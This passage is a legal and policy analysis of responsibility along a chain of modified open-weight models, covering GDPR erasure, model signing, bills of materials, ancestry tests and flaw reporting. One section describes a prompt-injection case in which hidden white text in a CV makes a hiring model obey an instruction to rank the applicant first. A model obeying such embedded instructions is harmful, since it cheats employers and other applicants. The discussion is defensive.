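### The chain, one operation at a time

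Suppose A's weights contain some personal data from the web, and that the models made by B, C and E can all produce a customer's telephone number.

| Operation | Who probably answers for it |
|---|---|
| Collecting text and training the base model | A |
| Publishing the base model | A |
| Fine-tuning on support records and publishing the result | B |
| Merging two models and publishing the result | C |
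| Quantising the merged model and offering it to the public | E |
| Ranking an employer's applicants | The employer, with F as its processor and E working for F |
| Keeping applications to improve the hiring tool | F |

A may share responsibility for its training data if other organisations helped to collect it. The Board wants authorities to decide this case by case, according to its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

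B is a controller for the fine-tuning because it chose the data and the purpose. This is true even if B received the records as a processor answering customers on behalf of other companies. The Swedish authority reaches the same conclusion in an example where a supplier analyses old support cases to improve its own customer service.

C may not know that its merged file contains anyone's telephone number, and it could argue that nobody can decide the purpose of processing data they don't know about. But C alone decided to make and publish the file, and B's model card may have given it reason to suspect a problem.

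Being a hobbyist also doesn't exempt C from the GDPR, though it might exempt C from the AI Act's rules for model providers and the Product Liability Directive. The GDPR exempts only purely personal or household activities, and the Court of Justice decided in 2003 that publishing someone's data on the open internet isn't one.

F has less responsibility under the GDPR than under the AI Act, where it is the provider of a high-risk system. Each employer decides to rank its applicants, so it is the controller for that ranking. The rejected bookkeeper should therefore bring her GDPR claim against the employer first. F would have only a processor's narrower liability, unless it also used her application for its own purposes.

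### Does publishing the weights make A a joint controller with B?

A has never met B, but the Court of Justice has found joint control between parties with no direct contact, and the Board's Opinion leaves the question open for AI models. There is a reasonable case that A is a joint controller, a role that doesn't require access to B's records. A published the weights so that others could adapt them, and it may have published fine-tuning scripts and a guide for beginners. Like the Jehovah's Witnesses' community, which knew that its preachers took notes, A knows in general terms that some companies will fine-tune its model on customer data. It also benefits commercially if a popular model attracts customers to its paid services, much as Fashion ID benefited from publicity on Facebook.

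A seems to have the better case. A doesn't decide whose data B uses, which data, for what purpose or for how long. No data flows from B's customers to A, whereas Fashion ID's button sent visitors' data straight to Facebook. A also has no organised relationship with the people who download its model, as the Witnesses' community had with its preachers. IAB Europe set detailed rules for how its members stored people's preferences, but a typical model licence doesn't specify how to process a customer's records. B could also have fine-tuned another company's model and got a similar result, so A's contribution wasn't really indispensable.

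Making A jointly responsible would also achieve little in practice. B's customers could send their requests to A, but A couldn't look up their records, correct B's model or divide the duties with a company it has never heard of. The reasoning that would make A a joint controller could also make the maker of a spreadsheet program a joint controller of every customer list typed into it.

So A probably isn't a joint controller for B's fine-tuning. That could change if A ran a partner programme in which it helped choose the training data and received the improved models. A remains responsible for publishing any personal data in its own weights, whatever B does.

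*Russmedia* hardly affects this conclusion. The Romanian marketplace in that case published a stranger's advertisement on its own site, whereas A doesn't publish B's model, and B doesn't need A's permission each time it uploads a file.

The judgment is a bigger problem for the repository that hosts B's file. A repository publishes other people's models, sorts them by task and popularity, and may accept uploads from people it can't identify. If it also uses the uploads for its own commercial ends, its position begins to resemble Russmedia's. The Swedish authority found that an app store normally has no role under the GDPR, but that wouldn't necessarily protect the repository, because the finding concerned data that customers later put into an application rather than personal data already inside the model.

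A moderator can read an advertisement and see that it describes someone's sex life, but can't tell from reading a file of weights whether it contains personal data. If a repository had to check models as Russmedia must check advertisements, it would need to run extraction attacks on every upload, and the results would still be uncertain. A court might require less, such as that the repository ask uploaders whether they trained on personal data and refuse anonymous uploads from those who did. Such a duty would be useful because B knows whether the training data included personal data and C usually doesn't.

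### Rules still in draft

The European Commission and the EDPB are late with their joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In November 2025, Bertuzzi and Brandstätter reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that regulators expected them in early 2026. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that a draft would follow in the coming months. In June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that a draft could still come soon and a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the two bodies do not appear to have published even a draft.

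The forthcoming guidelines may not help much with the invented chain. According to Roccia, an EDPB legal officer told a conference that they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. Accountability might include who is a controller after an open release, but the officer did not promise that in those remarks.

Lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR that the Commission proposed in November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Their position includes a new article that would expressly allow organisations to rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or run an AI model. Many developers already do this, though lawyers dispute whether they may (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The campaign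 group noyb criticises the plan in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026).

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. That would leave the dispute over weights to authorities and courts. None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Cornelißen, citing Rudl (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations would follow.

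The new article would make it easier for A and B to justify their training but, at least as these reports describe it, wouldn't settle whether C is a controller. People would presumably keep their right to object, which applies today whenever an organisation relies on legitimate interest.

### One request to delete a telephone number

Suppose a former customer of B types her name into the demonstration page on E's website, and the model outputs her telephone number. She asks E to delete the number.

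Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure on certain grounds, for instance if the controller no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or can't justify continuing after she objects. E normally has a month to respond. It can block her number on its own service the same day, but it can't remove her number from the quantised file. On the Hamburg view, blocking the number might be all anyone has to do, but on the Board's view the number is probably still in the weights, and E has to deal with the file as well.

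She can also ask E where it got her data. E can name C, and C can name B if it recorded which models it merged. Only B can find the original support record and confirm that the number is hers.

B should delete the record and then retrain A's model without it. At the speed assumed earlier for one Nvidia H100 GPU, this would take:

4.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours

That seems a reasonable thing to ask of B. It would be much harder if the number had come from the web text that A used. Retraining the base model would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, and B, C, D and E would then have to redo their work on the new version. An authority may consider technical and financial feasibility, so it might let A try to suppress the number with a small amount of further training instead of retraining the whole model.

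When B erases personal data, Article 19 also requires it to inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17 requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased. The EDPB mentions both articles as possibly relevant when one controller develops a model and another deploys it, but doesn't explain how to apply them to a public download.

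| Party | What it can do | Whom it must try to tell |
|---|---|---|
| B | Delete the record, retrain and replace its file | C, and anyone else who downloaded the old file |
| C | Repeat the merge with B's new file | E, and anyone else who downloaded the merged file |
| E | Block the number, then quantise and host C's new file | Anyone to whom it gave copies of the weights |
| F | Test its hiring tool on the new version | Employers, if the model gave them her number |

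A isn't in the table because the number was never in its model. B may have no list of who downloaded its file, so its reasonable steps might amount to posting a notice on the model's page and asking the repository to pass it on. If the notice names her, everyone who still has the old model will know what to type to get her number. If it doesn't, C can't test whether its new merge still produces the number, and has to trust that B's retraining worked.

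The process can easily stop at C. If C has abandoned its account, it won't read B's notice or answer her letter, and its old file will stay online. She could ask the repository to remove the file, and would have a stronger claim if the repository were itself a controller. E could stop using C's model and make its own merge from B's new file and D's. But people who downloaded the old files may still have them, and neither B nor C knows who they are. Each downloader may owe her erasure, but she can't send requests to people she can't identify.

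## Can a modified model's ancestry be recorded and checked?

The customer who wants her phone number erased can trace it from E back to B only if E and C both recorded where their models came from. Software companies have a similar problem because their programs contain a lot of code that other people wrote. They list each program's components, sign files so that recipients can detect changes, and publish signed statements of how they built a file. Companies and governments are now adapting all three practices to AI models. These practices work well when a file passes between parties unchanged, but less well when each party alters it.

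### A list of ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, including the components inside other components. When someone finds a flaw in a common piece of code, a company can search its lists for that code instead of asking every supplier. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include such a list in their technical documentation.

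Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and both now have fields for models and datasets. Both can also record that one model descends from another, SPDX with "ancestor" and "descendant" relationships and CycloneDX with a "pedigree" field. Grác and Ukrop point out in *Unpacking AI's black box* that SPDX's AI fields include the energy used in training but not the number of FLOP. A modifier who needed A's figure for the one-third test wouldn't find it there.

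The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners updated their general guidance in July 2026. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an SBOM should list each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and hash (a digital fingerprint). If something is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

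This guidance suits ordinary programs better than families of models. It defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation" of another. C's merged model can run without B's model, so B's model doesn't fit that definition. A footnote lets authors list copied code as if it were a separate component, and C could perhaps list its parent models the same way. But CISA added no elements specifically for AI.

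The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) covered those in separate guidance published in May. This guidance has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the list itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. Its definition of a dependency includes software that is "largely derived" from other software, which fits C's model much better. It also allows several producers for one model, whereas the general guidance specifies only one.

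However, the G7 guidance is voluntary and has no separate element for a model's parents. Lineage is part of the model's general description, along with its capabilities and limitations, and the examples include fine-tuning and distillation but not merging. If C wrote "based on B's support model" in that description, a person could understand it, but a program searching for every descendant of B's model might miss it.

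### What C can and cannot fill in

A short bill of materials for C's merged model might look like this:

| Entry | What C can write | How C knows |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version, producer | Merged model 1.0, by C | C chose them |
| Hash of the weights | A string of 64 characters | C calculates it |
| Parent models | B's and D's, with the hash of each file | C downloaded them |
| Method | Average, half of each | C's merge recipe |
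| Safety tests of the merged model | C's results, if it ran any | C's own tests |
| Base model | A's model, version 1.0 | B and D said so |
| Licence | The terms B and D passed on | B and D said so |
| A's training data | A link to A's public summary | A said so |
| B's training data | Unknown | **C cannot know unless B discloses it** |
| D's training data | Unknown | **C cannot know unless D discloses it** |
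| Computation B and D used | Unknown | **C cannot know unless they disclose it** |
| Whether the weights contain personal data | Unknown | **C can test for it but cannot rule it out** |

C can easily fill in the entries about its own work, but it can't fill in the ones that matter most to B's former customer, and to F if F has to account for its training data. Copying entries from one list to the next can also erase the distinction between unknown and withheld information. If B kept its data secret, its own list should describe the data as withheld. C might then copy the entry as "unknown", and E wouldn't know that B could answer the question.

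Few real models disclose the information needed for even this short list. In the study mentioned earlier, only 14% of models disclosed their training datasets. If A, B and D each had an independent 14% chance of doing so, C could list all three datasets in only 0.3% of cases. The true figure could easily be higher, because people who document their work may prefer to build on well-documented models. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing parent models, notes that Hugging Face's field for the base model is optional, unverified and often empty.

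Some of the gaps are permanent. Grác and Ukrop observe that details such as the hardware, software versions and number of FLOP are often available only during training. If B doesn't save them at the time, even B may be unable to supply them a year later.

### How to sign a model

A bill of materials is only useful if the recipient knows which file it describes. Signing solves this problem. Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a signing tool for models in April 2025, as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its file format. If B signs its model and C downloads it, the process works like this:

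1. B's software runs each file, including the weights and settings, through a hash function such as SHA-256. This turns a file of any size into a number that people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number.
2. The software puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only B has, and saves the signature in a small separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
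4. C's software uses B's public key to check that B signed this manifest and that nobody has altered it since.
5. It then hashes the files C downloaded and compares the results with the manifest. The check succeeds only if they all match.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, says that signing one list of file hashes is more convenient than signing every file. The computer can still hash several files at once, and a user who needs only some of them can check just those. The paper recommends checking the model again immediately before loading it, in case someone has changed it on the user's disk.

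C also has to know that the key belongs to B. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to check this without long-lived keys, which people can lose or leak. B logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that links B's identity to a key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the certificate and signature, so if a rogue employee signed a model in B's name, B could find the signature there.

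NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025, but signing is harder to establish on public repositories. Ralphbean, a contributor to Sigstore's model-signing project, proposes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that Hugging Face add its own signature to the files it receives. Hugging Face had no feature for this at the time, though developers can already upload a signature file with their model.

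A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. CoSAI warns that it doesn't guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2025) adds that the approach assumes nobody has compromised the computers that trained the model. If B's model repeats telephone numbers, C can use the signature to confirm that its copy is authentic, but not to detect this fault.

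### Why the parent's signature doesn't carry over

C's merge produces a new weight file, so B's signature no longer matches. Hash functions are designed to give unrelated results for similar files, so nobody can tell from the two hashes whether C's file is nearly identical to B's or unrelated to it. The same happens when E quantises C's model. C can use B's signature because it has B's file, but F can't because it only has access to E's service.

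CoSAI therefore wants the producer of every derived model to give it a new signature, whether it was made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or another method. It treats linking the signed models as a further stage, called signature chaining. Sigstore's model-transparency project, which develops the signing software, takes the position that a child's signature should be completely independent of its parent's. Under this approach, C should check B's signature before merging, then sign only its own files and name B's model in the bill of materials. The two approaches are compatible if C also signs the bill of materials, because the link to B's model is then in a signed statement.

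C would have three separate signed statements: one that identifies its files, one that lists their ingredients, and one that describes how it built them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains that the signature on the model shouldn't cover the other two statements. If it did, adding another statement later, such as the results of a security scan, could invalidate the signature.

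The disadvantage is that someone can remove an inconvenient statement without breaking the signature. Recipients can refuse models that lack the statements they require. But ralphbean expects that a company copying a model to its own repository may keep all, some or none of the earlier statements. If E kept none, F could refuse to use E's service but couldn't recover the missing history from the signature.

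### A signed account of how C built its file

Build statements usually follow the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) format, which records the process that ran, its settings, and the files it fetched. C's statement would record a merge, the half-and-half setting, and the hashes of B's and D's files. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, shows how to generate such statements on GitHub's and Google's cloud services. If a developer later found a flaw in training software, users could check which of their models it had affected.

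The statement's reliability depends on who writes it. If C merges the models on a laptop and writes its own statement, F has to trust C. If C uses a cloud service that records the inputs automatically, F can rely on the service instead. Either way, the statement covers only one step. It identifies the file C got from B but doesn't describe how B made it, so F would also need B's statement, and then A's.

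The steps that add the least to the model, merging and quantisation, are the easiest to verify because other people can repeat them. Anyone with B's file, D's file and C's recipe can calculate the average again. With the same software and settings, the result may match C's file exactly, and otherwise the weights should differ only by rounding errors. B's fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, because other people don't have the support records and training involves some randomness. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on B's honesty about that training, which introduced the personal data.

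### Working out ancestry from the weights

If someone doesn't declare a model's parent, or declares the wrong one, other people can sometimes find out by comparing models. According to *modelDNA*, the makers of Reflection-70B advertised it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but in September 2024 members of the public compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

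The tokeniser, the part of a model that splits text into tokens, is the simplest clue to ancestry but an unreliable one. Cisco points out that StableLM and Pythia use the same tokeniser although neither descends from the other. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for comparing two models, therefore reports tokeniser similarity but doesn't count it towards its verdict.

The kit relies mainly on weights. One of its five measures takes corresponding weights from the two models, as lists u and v, and calculates the cosine between them:

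cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Identical lists give 1, while lists from independently trained models should give almost 0, even if the models have the same design. Light fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so the result stays near 1. The kit combines this with measures of other parts of the model, such as how it represents individual tokens.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones, and the kit misclassified four of the 111. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers, or rebuilding the vocabulary before further training. The four appear to be related pairs that the kit failed to recognize, which would mean that it found 93% of the related pairs and did not label any unrelated pair as related.

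Finding no false alarms in 56 unrelated pairs is a good result, but the sample is too small to show that false alarms are very rare. A true rate of 5% could produce none in a sample of that size. If a repository compared a new model with 10,000 unrelated ones, even a rate of 1% would produce about 100 false matches. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error such a tool can make, so it uses cautious thresholds and gives no verdict in doubtful cases. This seems right, since a wrong match could lead someone to publicly accuse a developer of theft.

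Heavy retraining makes weights less reliable as evidence of ancestry. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based methods gave clearly lower similarity scores for some fine-tuned models, while its own method scored close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how models' attention changes when a prompt is slightly altered. With 60 such tests, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. These scores measure similarity rather than accuracy, but the wide gap makes it easy to choose a threshold for separating the two groups.

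Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder and rescale the weights so that the model gives exactly the same answers but a simple comparison fails. They can also change the model's structure. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers openly expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, and notes that most fingerprinting methods assume the two models have the same structure. C has no reason to do any of this, so its model would be easier to trace than one whose origin someone had tried to hide.

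### Can a merged model reveal its parents?

Finding that two models are related doesn't establish which came first. To determine the order, *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares them with other models from the same family, called witnesses. It also tested merges of two models that share a base, like the one C made. The method correctly placed the merge below the base in about 96% to 97% of cases with one witness, and in 97.5% to 100% with all the available witnesses.

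The method also worked after the researchers quantised every model in three families to 8 bits. It got the direction right for all 37 parent-child pairs using all witnesses, and for 93% to 97% of comparisons using only one witness. E's 4-bit rounding is coarser, so the results might be worse.

This test would probably show that C's model descends from A's, but it wouldn't identify B and D. *modelDNA* attempts that too, by finding the mixture of candidate parents that best matches the merged weights. In the simplest case, the program looks for the shares a and b that make this sum, taken over many sampled weights, as small as possible:

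Σ [w(C) − a·w(B) − b·w(D)]²

Suppose one weight is 0.30 in B's model, 0.10 in D's and 0.20 in C's, and a second weight is 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60 in the same order. Giving B's and D's models a share of one half each reproduces both of C's values exactly, so the sum of the errors is zero. The tool needs to read only about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly 1% to 2% of the file at two bytes per weight. But it needs B's and D's models as candidates. If B has deleted its model and nobody kept a copy or a fingerprint, the tool can't identify it.

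### When the weights are out of reach

F can only send text to E's service and read the answers, so it can't use any of these methods there. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that works with this limited access by looking for models that give unusually similar answers. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were genuine, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. With more prompts, it found more related pairs but sometimes reported more false matches, because it began to detect similarities between unrelated models.

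Those figures depend on how many of the tested pairs are related. Suppose a test flags 85 of 100 related pairs and 7 of 100 unrelated ones, so that 92% of its matches are genuine. On 10,000 pairs of which only 100 are related, the same test would still find 85 of them but would also flag about 690 unrelated pairs, so only about one match in nine would be genuine. The test is therefore much better for checking a specific suspicion than for searching a whole repository.

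F may well suspect, for instance, that E's model descends from A's. *Stemma* (2026) considers a similar case, in which the tester has full access to the original model but only text answers from the suspect model. F could have full access to A's model because its weights are public. However, the method assumes that the company running the suspect model hasn't tried to detect the test questions or change the model's answers to them.

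Cisco cites Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of why a model's ancestry matters. But Cisco's kit needs access to a model's weights, so a customer who could use Composer 2 only through Cursor's editor couldn't have checked it with the kit.

Even a perfect ancestry test would leave most of the responsibility question unanswered. It could disprove a claim by C to have trained its model from scratch, by showing that the model contains B's changes. But it couldn't establish what data B used, whether B had a legal basis for using it, or which of B's changes caused a particular fault.

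### Components and influences

A bill of materials works for software because components usually stay separate. If a program uses version 2.1 of a library and that version has a flaw, the company can install version 2.2 without changing the rest of the program. CISA also wants lists to be complete enough that customers can conclude a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed.

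Deleting B's name from C's list doesn't remove B's influence from the merged weights. To do that, C has to make the file again without B's model. The list also can't establish that C's model has B's fault, because averaging may have weakened the fault until it no longer appears. C has to test the merged model to find out.

A model can also be unsafe even if none of its listed ingredients has a fault. Choudhary and colleagues found that merging can nearly wipe out a safety skill, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can bring out a hidden behaviour. A bill of materials can help people identify which models to test, but unlike a list of software components, it can't show that a model is unaffected.

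Some parts of an AI system do behave like ordinary components. An adapter that nobody has merged into its base model is a separate file, so a company can list, remove or replace it. The whole model is also a component for F, which can switch to a different one. If B had published its work as an adapter and everyone after B had kept it separate, B's contribution would have been easy to remove. But C could not then have made its simple average of two complete models.

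### Should the law require these lists?

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make the most detailed recent case for a requirement in *Driving AI Transparency*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They argue that suppliers have little incentive to choose their models and data carefully because buyers can't currently tell whether they did. A company that already has a list can also respond faster when someone discovers a flaw. Friedman led much of the US government's earlier work on software bills of materials.

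They don't want governments to require an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) immediately, because nobody has agreed on what it must contain. They criticise the G7 list on the grounds that elements that aren't mandatory can't serve as a minimum, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose a phased approach for government suppliers:

- Contracts would first require a supplier to keep its own inventory of models, datasets and software, and to use it to assess new risks.
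- Within 540 days, an official working with industry, researchers and civil society would define the minimum contents of an AIBOM.
- Within another 180 days, procurement rules would require suppliers to provide one.

Their suggested fields include a model's lineage, though they acknowledge that merging and extensive retraining can make lineage hard to describe precisely. Unlike the G7, they treat lineage as a separate entry. They advise against writing the fields into legislation because the technology changes too quickly.

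Cost is one objection, and Friedman and Leiserson partly share it. If every customer demanded a different list, suppliers would have to present the same facts in many formats, and might spend money collecting details that nobody uses. That is a good reason to agree on a short list first. The cost should be tiny for someone like C, whose merging software already has the parents' names and could add their hashes automatically. Reconstructing the origin of every document in A's 15 trillion tokens would cost far more.

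Secrecy is harder to overcome. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, so the lists would be least complete for some of the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and make suppliers record the gaps openly, hoping that pressure from customers gradually changes the norm. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, suggests that a supplier could deposit the information with a third party, have an outside reviewer examine it, or disclose it only under stricter confidentiality terms. Any of these could work between E and F, which have a contract, but not between C and an anonymous uploader.

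The most serious objection is that a list can be false. Grác and Ukrop note that most users couldn't check an AIBOM against the model they received, and CISA's guidance doesn't cover checks of accuracy. A signature makes it harder for B to deny having made a statement, but B can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Friedman and Leiserson point to laws against false claims and to outside certification, while Foley warns that a supplier's own statement may not be enough in a major lawsuit. Ancestry tests could expose some false claims about parents, but there is no comparable test for a complete list of training data.

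The objections are good reasons to keep the requirement modest, but some requirement is still justified. Even an unverified list tells people whom to ask, and a false entry gives them grounds to sue. But a rule for government suppliers would apply to F only if F sold to the government, and to E only through F's contract. C gives its model away and has no customers who could demand anything. Hugging Face could influence C more easily, by refusing to publish a derived model until the uploader either names its parents and gives the hash of each file or states that they are unknown.

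## Who must warn and repair when a flaw is found in a widely copied model?

When a fault appears, even a perfect record of which model descends from which is useful only if somebody uses it to pass on a warning. Software companies have a routine for handling flaws in code that thousands of products share, but most of its steps are harder to carry out with a model.

### How software companies handled Log4j

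A researcher who finds a flaw in shared code normally reports it privately to whoever maintains the code, so that attackers don't hear about it first. The flaw gets a number in CVE, an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The maintainer then releases a fix and a public notice, and each user has to install the new version.

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer privately reported that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. Log4j's volunteer maintainers released a first fix for the flaw, CVE-2021-44228, about two weeks later.

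Repairing all the products that contained Log4j took much longer. *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, looked at a US government list of 2,100 software vendors. About a third had fixed the flaw. For more than half, nobody had recorded whether they were affected or had fixed it. CIO Dive reports that one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, equal to about 16 people working full time for a year. The *CSRB Review*, a US government inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, found that many companies couldn't quickly work out where they had the vulnerable code. The board expected unrepaired copies to survive for perhaps a decade or longer.

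Attackers exploited the flaw less than experts had predicted, so the routine probably prevented a lot of harm. But Log4j was a favourable case, because a company that found the old component could replace it without changing the rest of its program.

### The same steps with A's model

Suppose a researcher discovers a sentence that makes A's model obey any instruction in the text it reads. A job applicant could put that sentence in a CV in white letters, followed by an instruction to rank the applicant first. The flaw may well survive in C's merged model, because merges often inherit weaknesses from the original chat model.

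The researcher first has to find out where to report the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many AI researchers didn't know which systems existed or which applied to a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. If the researcher finds the flaw through F's hiring tool, F may not know that the model came from A, and C may have no contact address.

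Private reporting also carries a risk that depends on the developer's country. The Cyber Safety Review Board was concerned that China's disclosure rules could give the Chinese government early access to new software vulnerabilities, which it could then exploit. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, though it isn't clear whether those rules would cover a fault in a model's behaviour.

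Harmful behaviour also has no agreed equivalent of a CVE number. Longpre and colleagues found that classifications of flaws don't translate easily between reporting systems. An agreed number wouldn't be enough either. A software notice can list the affected versions, but the hidden sentence might work nine times out of ten on A's model, half the time on C's and hardly ever on somebody else's fine-tune. Each modifier would have to test its own model to find out whether the notice applied.

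A corrected version 1.1 won't repair the models that others have already built on version 1.0. The most reliable repair is for B, C, D and E to redo their work on the new version, and for F to then test its tool again. They all have to spend money because of A's mistake. B needs only about 33 hours on one GPU, which is cheap, but it also needs the original support records. It may have deleted them, since the GDPR doesn't let companies keep personal data longer than necessary. Larger modifiers would pay far more. Harvey, for example, would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours if a flaw in Kimi K3 forced it to repeat its two months of training on 150 GPUs.

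C could try a shortcut by adding A's correction directly to its own weights:

w(C, repaired) = w(C) + [w(A, version 1.1) − w(A, version 1.0)]

Suppose A's correction raised a weight from 0.20 to 0.23. If that weight is 0.26 in C's model, adding the same 0.03 gives a repaired value of 0.29. This takes minutes and needs no training data. It may work, because Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues made specialised models safer by adding weight changes in a similar way. But Choudhary and colleagues found that larger changes can override smaller ones when models are merged, so changes by B and D might cancel A's correction. C would have to test the result before relying on it.

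A notice about a model flaw is harder to time than one about a software flaw. Log4j's maintainers could publish a fix that users could install the same day. If A publishes the sentence, any applicant can use it against any unrepaired descendant, and some descendants will never be repaired. If A keeps the sentence secret, C can't test for it. A reasonable compromise might be for A to give the sentence privately to the modifiers and hosts it can identify, then publish it after a fixed period, but A can identify very few of them.

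F can act fastest. It could remove hidden text from CVs before the model reads them, probably within a day, without changing any weights. That would protect F's customers from this trick, but not the customers of other companies that use C's model.

### Who must act under the AI Act?

The AI Act does not require A to warn anyone about the hidden sentence or to repair its model, because the duties for ordinary general-purpose models cover only documentation and copyright. If A's model had systemic risk, Article 55 would require A to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission used its powers to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety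 practices in response. An open-weight developer could answer the same questions fully while thousands of faulty copies remained in use.

F will have much stricter duties once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. High-risk systems must resist attempts to manipulate their output. Under Article 20, if F has reason to think its tool doesn't meet the requirements, F must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and tell the employers who use it. These duties apply even though the fault began with A.

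Article 73 also requires F to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A tool that gives lower scores to people over 50 would probably count, because it may break equality law, but an applicant cheating with the hidden sentence probably wouldn't, even though other applicants lose out.

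In both cases the warnings go to F's customers and to authorities. Neither article requires F to tell E, C, B or A, so another company using C's model might not hear about the flaw.

### Are weights a product under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and hardware products that connect to a device or network, includes a duty to send warnings back up the supply chain. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and 72 hours to give more detail, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). They must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

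This reporting duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. An applicant's successful use of the hidden sentence would probably trigger it, but the researcher's discovery wouldn't. The lower scores for people over 50 wouldn't trigger it either, because they don't result from an attack. The two laws cover different faults in the same hiring tool.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) specifically covers flaws in shared components. If attackers exploit a flaw in a component, every manufacturer whose product contains that flaw must report it, and so must the component's maker if it placed the component on the market. If the flaw can't be exploited in a particular product, the manufacturer doesn't have to notify the authorities, but it must still tell whoever makes or maintains the component. That duty comes from Article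 13(6), which applies from December 2027 and also requires manufacturers to share any fix they have written. It would have worked well for Log4j, because one group of maintainers could have passed each fix to everyone.

How F sells its tool partly determines whether any of this applies to the invented chain. The tool is a product if employers install it, but probably a service outside the Act if they only log in to a website. E's hosting is almost certainly a service outside the Act too.

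It also depends on whether a file of weights is software, which the Act defines as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that computer code can generally mean either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads and multiplies, so they are neither. On this wording, bare weights probably aren't a product, although the program that usually comes with them is. Weights have a better chance of counting as software under product liability law, which doesn't define the term.

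The Act also defines a component as software or hardware, so if weights aren't software, F wouldn't strictly have to tell anyone upstream about a flaw in them. F's product as a whole would still have to be secure with the model inside it. The law firm CMS's *AI in every product* reads the Act more broadly, treating anyone who builds a model into their own product as a manufacturer and fine-tuning as a strong sign of a substantial modification. That seems right for F if it sells installed software, but applying it to B assumes that A's weights were already a product.

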